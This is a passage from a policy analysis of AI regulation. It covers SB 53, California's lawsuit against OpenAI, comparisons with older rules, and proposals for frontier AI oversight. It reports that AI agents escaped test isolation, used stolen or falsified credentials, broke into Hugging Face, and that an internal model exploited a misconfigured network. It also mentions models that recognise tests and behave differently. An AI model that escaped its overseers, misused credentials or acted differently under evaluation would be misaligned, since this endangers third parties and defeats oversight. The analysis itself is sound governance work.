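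Three of the four kinds of incident require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to have occurred. That makes the reporting duty easy to apply, but it doesn't cover most near misses. SB 1047 would have handled this case better. It defined a reportable incident partly as a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it gave developers 72 hours to report one. The Carnegie report, published four months after the break-in, concludes among other things that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

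SB 53's other duties did apply. OpenAI had to explain in its framework how it managed the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, and it had to do what the framework described. If OpenAI promised well-isolated tests and constant monitoring, the break-in is strong evidence that it did not deliver them. But if it promised only to review its precautions regularly, it may have complied with SB 53 throughout.

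### California's suit

The first official responses also relied on general laws. MLex reports that in August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* gives the number of states as 15. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November.

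The complaint's opening page cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law, which dates from the 1930s, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares, which dates from 1872. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises how the complaint applies them:

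- OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its models, and its agents used stolen or falsified credentials, which were fraudulent practices.
- It developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk, which was unfair.
- It created a public nuisance, because its agents obstructed other people's use of their property and its unsafe practices endanger anyone with a device connected to the internet. This also makes its practices unlawful.

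Some of Bonta's accusations closely resemble breaches of SB 53, but the law is not among the legal grounds in this summary. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and gave the public false assurances. The most likely reason for relying on older, general laws is that they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works, while SB 53 provides for a fine. The unfairness claim also comes close to the duty of reasonable care that Newsom vetoed, but it does not require the feared harm to be critical.

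Bonta wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, repay money it obtained unfairly and surrender any profits from the violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counts 80 losses of control, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it counts one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, the total is $5 billion. Courts sometimes reach high counts. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

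OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, including by publishing technical and independent reports. But Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Other labs' failures would not excuse OpenAI's under either law, but they might make it harder to prove that its precautions were unfair by industry standards.

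Bonta has not yet proved any of this, and the public-nuisance claim is especially uncertain. An attack on one company's servers wrongs that company, so he has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing threatens the wider public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the danger of rogue agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks. Such interference would harm the public, but most of it hasn't happened.

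If California wins, it may face the problem the Federal Trade Commission had in the LabMD case, where a federal court refused to enforce an order for "reasonable" security. That ruling doesn't bind a California court, but an order to test models with adequate safeguards would be just as hard to enforce, because somebody would have to decide whether, for example, a test environment with one narrow connection to a software library was adequate. Vinyas calls the order Bonta is seeking "somewhat underspecified" and notes that some other states' suits are more concrete. One of their requests is that OpenAI stop developing new models until outsiders have verified its guardrails.

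The investigation has produced evidence even before any ruling, because OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control in response to Bonta's inquiries. SB 53 is designed to make companies report this kind of information routinely, but their reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the state may have known more than the public did.

### Whether general law is enough

The suit gives some support to people who think AI needs fewer special rules. At the press conference, Bonta argued that the law is the same for a car, a toy or an AI model: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The law professor Zephyr Teachout develops this argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She writes that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to seek their own regulator and exemptions from state and antitrust law,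 although tort, consumer-protection and criminal law already cover dangerous products.

Teachout's argument relies on deterrence. Companies that expect to pay for harm take more care, and investors avoid products that could bring huge liabilities. Securities law adds pressure by making companies disclose serious risks before they sell shares to the public. She points out that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to reveal dangers that regulators had missed. She also wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens, because an industry can capture one federal agency more easily than fifty states. She doesn't oppose new safety laws, but she wants legislators to add them to existing law rather than replace it.

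This case is strong for harms on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any kind of business practice, so Bonta didn't need to establish how much compute OpenAI had used or whether its agents had "deceived" anyone under a legal definition. He sued within four months. British ministers, by contrast, needed new legislation before they could begin to write duties for some chatbots.

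Deterrence works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the cost, and the dead can't be compensated at all. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

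That filing also casts doubt on Teachout's claim that investors won't fund a company that discloses such a risk. Suppose investors think an AI company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that makes its shares worthless and a 95% chance of growing tenfold. They can lose only what they put in, so they expect to end up with 9.5 times their money on average, however much the disaster would harm everyone else.

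Courts are also slow. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued companies that had sold lead paint, and eventually won under California's public-nuisance law. The remaining defendants did not settle until 2019, for $305 million, and children grew up in houses with lead paint in the meantime. The case took longer than large language models have existed. Garrett Baker, a reader of Vinyas's summary, doubted that the OpenAI suit would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues.

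Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. Hugging Face could probably meet that condition, but a person who fears that next year's model will help someone make a pathogen could not, and the nonprofits may struggle to meet it too. Teachout's call for stronger private rights to sue partly addresses this, but a right that begins with a loss still comes too late for the worst cases. The attorney general doesn't need to show such a loss, and a court can order an end to a public nuisance before the worst harm occurs. For catastrophic risk, general law therefore depends heavily on the attorney general learning of the danger in time, and even OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack until Hugging Face told it.

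## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the answers to the four questions for all nine rules. Each answer describes the rule as it stood when the new technology arrived, before anyone amended it.

| Rule and technology shift | Does the rule reach the new technology? | Does the standard still state what is required? | Can anyone check compliance? | Did anyone enforce it with effect? |
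|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act: chatbots | Partly | Doubtful | With difficulty | Not yet |
| GDPR: language models | Yes | Yes, but nobody can fully comply | With difficulty | Briefly |
| Safeguards Rule of 2003: cloud storage and remote theft | Yes | Yes, but vaguely | Rarely | Only after breaches |
| Market Access Rule: faulty software and AI agents | Yes | Yes, for each broker | Mostly | Only after losses |
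| Basel's 99% test: mortgage securities | Yes | No | Yes | Too late |
| Diesel limits: engine software | Yes | Yes | Not in the laboratory | Yes, after seven years |
| Aircraft safety target: flight software | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Mostly, but not for the 737 MAX |
| EU AI Act as proposed in 2021: ChatGPT | Barely | Probably | Untested | Untested |
| SB 53: agents that escape from tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | No known case |

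Several of these verdicts are debatable. The verdict on the AI Act applies to the 2021 draft, which never became law in that form. The final Act covers ChatGPT, though lawyers dispute whether it covers models that escape during testing.

The GDPR clearly requires firms to correct false data, but no developer can reliably do that inside a trained model, so "yes" overstates the case. "Briefly" refers to Italy's emergency order, which led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks. A court struck down the fine that followed.

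The bank row covers only the 1996 test. SR 11-7, the wider US guidance on models, would do better on its standard.

Aircraft are rated "indirectly" under checking because inspectors review how manufacturers write flight software. A stricter rating would be "no", since nobody can show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits AI agents well, but each company decides how much risk to accept.

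Seven of the nine rules covered the new technology. Only the bank rule gets a plain yes for checking, and no rule gets one for enforcement.

### Whether standards outlast scope terms

The Online Safety Act and the AI Act both support the idea that a standard outlasts a scope term that describes a technology. *Recurring Dilemmas*, by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), offers an explanation. It observes that drafters often use a familiar word as shorthand for a broader idea, such as "document" for any preserved communication, and that this works until technology separates the two. The Online Safety Act used "user-to-user service" as shorthand for a place where people come across harmful material, but chatbots can expose people to such material without being that kind of service. Bennett Moses's own example is a 1992 US law meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying.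 Congress wrote it around digital tapes, so it missed most of the copying that people later did over the internet.

Scope terms that describe a relationship or an effect have lasted better. The Market Access Rule, whose scope depends on who can send orders to an exchange, needed no new wording for AI. Neither did the GDPR, whose scope depends on whether someone could identify a person.

The bank rule is an exception to the pattern because its scope covered mortgage securities without amendment, but its standard ignored the size of rare losses. The Online Safety Act's standard may also prove faulty, if Rei-Anderson is right that it suits viral posts better than private conversations. The comparison also makes standards in general look better than they should, because a standard can't fail on a new technology that a narrow scope term excludes. The AI Act's high-risk duties, which remain untested,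 are an example.

### Whether measurable standards fail through their tests

A measurable standard can fail because its test stops tracking the result that matters. Diesel limits and the 99% test both failed this way, but for different reasons. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, distinguishes fraud and gaming from "teaching to the test", where a firm meets the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best. Volkswagen's software was fraud. A car that weakens its exhaust cleaning whenever the air is colder than a laboratory may be closer to teaching to the test. UBS's exceptions required neither, because the prices of its securities began to behave differently, and a regulator looking only for cheating would have missed that change.

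JPMorgan's losses fit the pattern less well, because the bank had a good estimate of them and nobody acted on it. The 737 MAX is another exception, because the strictest requirement never applied to the fault as Boeing had classified it.

Limits on the size of trades seem less likely to stop serving their purpose. They cap the dollars a broker could lose, whereas the NOx measured in a laboratory is only a sample of what a car emits elsewhere. Even so, a firm can set its limit too high, or leave it off one trading desk, as Citigroup did.

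### Whether regulators turn general duties into specific ones

The best-supported pattern is that detailed rules or codes develop under a general duty, as they did in six of the nine cases: online safety, customer data, trading, bank capital, aircraft and the AI Act. Pressure for more detail came from several sources. Small firms wanted to know what to do, the FTC had no examiners to tell them, and the court in the LabMD case refused to enforce an order that merely required reasonable security.

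Diesel regulators moved the emissions test onto the road, which brought it closer to the result without telling carmakers which equipment to fit. The GDPR has kept its general wording, and courts and data protection authorities interpret it case by case. Under SB 53, companies write the detail themselves. US bank regulators, by contrast, removed generative AI from their guidance in April 2026.

A general duty can still work even if it needs new lists of detailed rules. The aircraft target has lasted longer than any other standard here, and it has some of the most detailed rules under it. But someone has to replace those rules in time. RTCA has revised its software standard repeatedly, while the FTC spent almost seven years on one major revision.

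### Whether general standards punish better than they prevent

Most new inventions don't require a new law of murder because, as Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. The SEC's case against Knight and the ban on defeat devices worked the same way. A court or regulator judges one set of facts afterwards, but a firm has to guess in advance which of thousands of possible faults will matter, and a word like "reasonable" gives it little help.

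Aircraft rules are the clearest exception. Manufacturers need approval before airlines can carry passengers, so a general target has much of its effect before anyone is hurt. Under the GDPR, Italy's early order had more effect than its penalty. X also repaired its age gate while Ofcom was still investigating. In all of these cases, an official dealt directly with the firm and could stop or fine it, which may matter more than how general the standard is.

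The record is also biased, because a prevented accident doesn't result in a penalty notice. General standards would therefore look better at punishing than at preventing, even if they had prevented many accidents.

### What the better survivors had

The aircraft target and the Market Access Rule held up best, and both got frequent feedback from accidents or smaller failures. A faulty trading program can lose money within minutes, and investigators examine airliner crashes in detail. Diesel exhaust gave no such feedback, because drivers can't see nitrogen oxides. A patient may never learn that someone has matched her name to a supposedly anonymous record. UBS probably took eight years without an exception as a good sign.

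Feedback is useful only to someone who can get the evidence and understand it. Aircraft regulators normally see a design before it carries passengers, and they employ specialists to question it. When the FAA knew too little about MCAS, much of that protection disappeared. The FTC rarely saw the internal workings of the firms it regulated. But access and expertise are not enough. Citigroup's supervisors identified a weakness and still let it persist for years.

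Somebody also has to bear the harm while regulators correct the rule. Knight's losses did not bring down the stock market. The 737 MAX crashes were far worse, but regulators could ground the remaining aircraft while Boeing changed the design. Once thousands of people have downloaded a medical dataset, nobody can retrieve every copy.

Frontier AI resembles aviation in some ways and the dataset in others. Everyday faults are frequent, and near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in can reveal a weakness with little harm if companies report them. But a catastrophe might leave no chance to correct anything afterwards. We can't tell from the cases which of these conditions matters most, because aviation has had more of all of them than most other fields.

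### The debate on technology-neutral law

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, notes that people who recommend technology-neutral law mean several things by it. They may want a law to treat existing technologies equally, or to keep working for technologies that don't exist yet, and a law that does the first may not do the second.

Old laws that lack neutrality show why it is useful. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard) cites a New York law, still on the books in 2019, that required public passenger elevators to have a seat for the operator. It contrasts such rules with Rwanda's approach to civilian drones, which sets a safety threshold and lets companies experiment with ways to meet it. Neutral wording can also help legislators who agree on an aim but not on its details. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) recommends neutral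 wording for US surveillance law after forty years of technological change.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the general tools of the common law are already the most powerful way to govern new technology. It argues that special rules are brittle, protect established firms and discourage experiments. California's quick suit against OpenAI partly supports this view, although the suit relies on statutes as well as older legal ideas. Aviation is a serious problem for the argument because its safety record depends on a specialist regulator and many special rules.

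Critics object that neutral wording is often vague, sometimes to the point of being meaningless, and New Zealand's "adequate", Britain's "proportionate" and the EU's "appropriate" support this. But Crootof and Ard use two local rules to show that neutrality and vagueness are separate properties. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is exact and applies to any machine, while a rule that asks people with leaf blowers to be courteous is vague even though it names one. Regulators can therefore avoid vagueness without naming a technology by setting a number. Judging by the cases of diesel cars and bank models, they then need a way to test compliance that keeps up with what firms do.

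Bennett Moses raises a more fundamental objection, that for many goals no wording is both useful now and suited to every future invention. Suppose a law requires every new car to stop within a set distance on a wet road. It treats all known brakes equally. Then someone invents a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off anything it hits. The law would prohibit this car even though it is safe. Legislators could choose a more general goal, but if they kept generalizing, they would reach a duty to "act so as to preserve human life", which would tell a car designer almost nothing.

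Neutral language can also hide assumptions. *Structuring Techlaw* gives the example of rest stops for truck drivers, which make little sense for a truck that drives itself. *On technology neutral policies for e–identity* similarly finds that neutral identity law fails to address new systems that change what identification involves. The nine cases contain several such assumptions. Boeing classified MCAS on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly, and the AI Act exempts testing on the assumption that a model is harmless until its release.

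Another legal scholar, Paul Ohm, worries about the opposite error, where a neutral law expands to situations that legislators never considered. In 1994 Congress required US telecommunications carriers to make their networks easy to wiretap. It had mostly studied digital telephone switches, but in 2005 regulators applied the law to broadband internet, over the objections of libraries and universities. An extended rule can also be impossible to follow. Crootof and Ard describe naval treaties of the 1930s that required submarines, like surface warships, to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. Submarines had no room for the crew, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The GDPR's duty to correct personal data is nearly impossible to follow when it applies to a language model. Among the nine cases, though, vagueness and hidden assumptions caused more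 trouble than overreach.

Ohm sees a benefit in specific laws, which Crootof and Ard also report: when people move to a new technology, these laws expire in practice, and legislators have to look at the problem again. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a discouraging example. Its drafters expected it to last a decade or two before needing an update, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Congress has still not changed many of its important parts, although members have introduced bills to update it in every Congress for the past 15 years. The Supreme Court filled some gaps, but its rulings in four leading cases came almost five to more than nine years after the search. In a later case, the company had changed its service before the Court heard the argument and could no longer answer the kind of warrant in dispute.

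Expiry also doesn't help with a specific safe harbour such as HIPAA's list of identifiers, which keeps protecting firms after technology has moved on.

Bennett Moses concludes that legislators should look for durability in the whole legal system instead of in the wording of one statute. Legislatures can set fairly general goals, expert agencies can supply and update the detail, and courts can interpret both according to their purpose. The nine cases mostly support this, and aviation supports it strongly. They give less support to the expectation that agencies will act faster than legislatures. The EU banned nudification apps within months of the Grok scandal, while the technical standards for its high-risk duties were still unfinished after five years.

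### What the cases cannot settle

The verdicts in the table are judgements, and the technological changes behind them differ greatly in size. Moving from filing cabinets to cloud storage tests a rule less than the arrival of general-purpose AI does. The nine rules are also not a random sample, so the number that fit a pattern is a poor guide to how common the pattern is elsewhere.

Controlled comparisons are rare. HIPAA comes closest because it lets hospitals either follow a list or use an expert, but hospitals choose which to do, and one that pays for an expert may be more careful in other ways too. European and American trading rules differ in their detail, but the markets and supervisors also differ.

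It is harder still to know what a prescriptive rule would have done in the same case. Coglianese advises officials to examine performance-based rules and their alternatives with equal care, including how each would be enforced. A US rule that required urea systems in diesel cars but set no limit on NOx might not have prevented Volkswagen's excess emissions, because one of the Volkswagens that failed on the road had such a system and the company's software cut the controls back. Walls like New Zealand's leaked under more prescriptive codes abroad. But a rule that required an automatic block on the total value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's mistaken sale.

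That last rule is easy to write in hindsight. A fair comparison would use the list officials would have written before the accident, but for most of these cases no such list exists.

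## How a frontier AI rule could be drafted to last

Officials are still writing the first lists of requirements for frontier AI, so they can still learn from how older rules fared. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and their leaders want a bill. Five US proposals were in circulation in late 2026.

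In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the whole frontier. Anthropic's staff had already turned an earlier company framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, into legislative text for some congressional offices. Amodei later admitted mistakes in the process and said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

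In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) gives their reasons). The bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI proposes that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become before safety catches up.

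| Proposal | Whom it covers | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Companies at or near the frontier | Assess risks from the start of training, and keep safety in step with capability | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic's circulated text | Frontier developers | Test models and report on their risks | Evaluators, who need no licence |
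| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Auditors, twice a year |
| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Set up safety teams and internal controls | Auditors the companies hire |
| OpenAI's limits | Companies that adopt them | Stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough | Mainly the companies themselves |

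### Whom the rule covers

A rule can apply to a model, a company or an activity. The EU and California start from the model and use compute thresholds, which become outdated as training gets more efficient.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the company rather than the model. Developers already change their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, so "the model" may stop being a definite thing to regulate. Several thresholds also missed the first reasoning models, although these were plainly at the frontier. A company is a more stable target, and a rule that covers it can apply to its security and research practices and to every model it builds, including those it never sells.

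The Market Access Rule supports Ball's argument. It puts duties on the broker, so it needed no amendment when AI agents began to trade. But a rule on companies still has to define which companies it covers. California uses revenue, which misses a well-funded startup with no sales. Spending on AI development would be a better measure, because the startup has to spend before it can build anything dangerous. A spending threshold would still miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

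Regulating activities works well where a particular use causes the harm, such as making payments for a bank, but badly for general-purpose models, as the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act showed. Amodei's speed limit also depends on an activity, the use of one model to improve the next. Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* what that would include. It might cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to speed up part of a training program, or one who lets an agent run experiments and choose the best result. Lorica doubts anyone could say what a ban prohibits unless the activity is clearly defined.

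It is probably best to define a rule's coverage by company and let officials add smaller firms whose models prove dangerous. The Great American AI Act draft takes the first half of this approach. It focuses on frontier developers and leaves most businesses that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). That scope is reasonable for dangers that only a developer can test for, but it leaves out a power company that connects a model to its controls.

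### What result it requires

The four main options are a numerical limit on risk, a duty of reasonable care, a duty to follow the company's own plan, and a limit on capability.

The first option is modeled on aviation, and in June Amodei proposed regulating AI on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration. With a numerical limit, every company would know how strict to be. But nobody could confirm by testing that a system met a very low limit, because the 3/n bound applies to AI as it does to flight software. A reasonable care standard adapts to new technology, but companies mostly learn what it requires after something has gone wrong. Under a duty to follow their own plans, as in California's SB 53, companies benefit from promising little.

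OpenAI's proposal takes the fourth option. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's ability to predict text underlies most of what it can do, and that companies should use this ability as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, or token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

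*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute because it also reflects gains in efficiency. A limit on perplexity would therefore become outdated more slowly than a compute threshold.

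Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. First, companies measure loss after the first stage of training, so it excludes what a model later gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and three OpenAI models show that this gain can be large.

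| Model | Loss after the first stage | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If a rule had required a loss of at least 0.88, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

The second drawback is that the measure is easy to game. A company can alter the figure by rearranging its training or changing the format of the test. JPMorgan halved its reported risk in 2012 by changing the model that calculated it, and a company close to a perplexity limit would have a similar incentive. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures fall, but not the figures themselves.

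Third, a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the figures for OpenAI's models support the first objection.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into methods the cap doesn't cover, which would reduce its effect.

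Perplexity is therefore more useful for deciding when a model needs closer inspection than whether it is safe. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Bank regulators similarly stopped relying on a single daily estimate of losses after 2008.

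### Who tests, and how

Ball would give most of the checking to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball expects a single government regulator to adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification.

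New Zealand tried something close to Ball's proposal when it let private certifiers compete with councils to approve buildings, which led to a race to the bottom. Lorica has a similar worry about credit rating agencies, which before 2008 took payment from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but competition for customers would work against them.

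Suppose five licensed auditors examine frontier models. Four each approve 70% of the models they see, and the fifth approves 95%. If companies choose their own auditor, the fifth will soon have most of the business. If an agency assigns the auditor and collects the fee, leniency brings in no extra work. Amodei's outline requires testing by the government or by licensed third parties (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic's circulated text was weaker because its evaluators would not need a licence, The Next Web reported in October. The Great American AI Act draft would have auditors examine the leading companies twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

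Reuters reports that six companies agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The first auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

Amodei wants companies that comply with safety law to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on this and agrees. Ball would instead offer companies protection from lawsuits, because a voluntary scheme needs a way to attract members. A compulsory scheme doesn't need that incentive, and keeping companies liable provides a second check if an auditor is wrong.

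Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in banks. They could then study how a model behaves in ordinary work, which would help with models that recognise a test and behave differently in it. But Citigroup's supervisors knew about its weak controls for years before its trader's error, so someone also needs the power to act on what evaluators find.

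### What counts as compliance in the meantime

A broad standard leaves companies and officials unsure what to do when it first takes effect. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that legislators start by requiring companies to follow high-level principles, such as that a frontier system should be safe and secure, along with a few specific rules where good practice is already clear. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how companies apply the principles, while the government urgently builds up its own expertise. The requirements would become more specific as everyone learns more.

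Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that a heavier use of rules might be better if some of them are wrong. The assumptions are that:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
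- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The last assumption is more plausible for a frontier developer with a large legal department than it was for a mortgage broker under the Safeguards Rule. The fifth and sixth are harder to reconcile. A regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognise bad practice, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. That is why the second and third steps matter so much, and New Zealand's building reform took the first step without them.

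The case for prescriptive rules is strongest where a good practice is already known and anyone can see whether a company follows it. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, makes an exception for the security of training. After its agents' escapes, OpenAI cut off live internet access, added several layers of isolation and used its strongest models to attack those defences. Even so, an internal model exploited a badly configured network in September and got limited internet access.

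A rule that a training system must have no live internet connection is easy to understand. An inspector can check it without knowing what the model can do, and a court can enforce it, unlike the vague order in the LabMD case. It would also have applied to a kind of model nobody had imagined when legislators wrote it. Aircraft regulators' ban on any single failure that could cause a catastrophe is similarly easy to check.

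Prescriptive rules go out of date, as HIPAA's list of identifiers did, and companies may do only what the rules require. To limit the damage, each item on a list could expire unless officials renew it, and following the list could protect a company only until it has reason to know of a danger the list doesn't address. This limit on protection would leave companies with some uncertainty, but Schuett and colleagues' seventh assumption suggests they could handle it.

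### When officials review the rule

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report on models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

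If the trend continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) in n months.

| Age of the rule | Growth in time horizon | Time horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 18 months | 32 times | 860 hours |
| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

If officials wrote a rule for models that can do a few days' work, two years later it would apply to models that can do more than a year's work (a year is roughly 2,000 hours for a full-time employee).

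The formula also gives the longest interval between revisions that keeps growth in the time horizon below a factor of k. That interval is 3.6 × log₂(k) months, or about 7 months for a factor of four and 12 months for a factor of ten. It has to include the time a revision takes. If officials start a review every year and need six months to finish it, the text in force will be 18 months old by the time they replace it, and the time horizon will have grown 32-fold. The FTC took almost seven years over its last major revision of the Safeguards Rule. The formula gives a growth factor of about six million for that period, but the trend can't sensibly be extended that far.

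The time horizon leaves out a lot that matters for safety:

- It counts success half the time, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless to a hospital but very useful to a hacker who can try again.
- It comes largely from software tasks, so it reveals little about how well a model can persuade people or help with a pathogen.
- It doesn't register how many copies of a model are running, what they can access or how well anyone supervises them.

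A rule's definition of a catastrophe can stay the same for decades, but its list of tests for dangerous abilities may need replacing within months as models improve. So officials should review the parts of a rule on different schedules, and do so early after any serious incident. Legislators also have to give someone the power to make changes quickly, as the AI Act does for its compute threshold and SB 53 does not.

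### What happens if nobody can show that a model is safe

Evaluators may often be unable to tell whether the most capable models meet the standard, in which case the party with the burden of proof loses.

According to The Next Web's report, Anthropic's circulated text would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Suppose a model passes every test, but evaluators suspect it recognised the tests. Their suspicion wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous, so the company could release it under Anthropic's text. An aviation-style rule would make the company wait until it could prove the model safe. Amodei's proposals are closer to the aviation-style rule. In June he wanted officials to block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high standards, and his November outline adds power over training and internal use.

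The aircraft record supports putting the burden on the company, because regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash and the second came less than five months later. But a company with that burden would have to hold back a model that might be perfectly safe and could speed up medical research, while competitors in other countries carried on. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable.

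A waiting period avoids the question of proof. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. To prevent this, Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

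Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would take six generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's waits would then add 84 days, and the proposed legal ones 360 to 540 days. Even the longer delay helps only if people learn something during it, because it ends whether or not anyone has found out that the model is safe.

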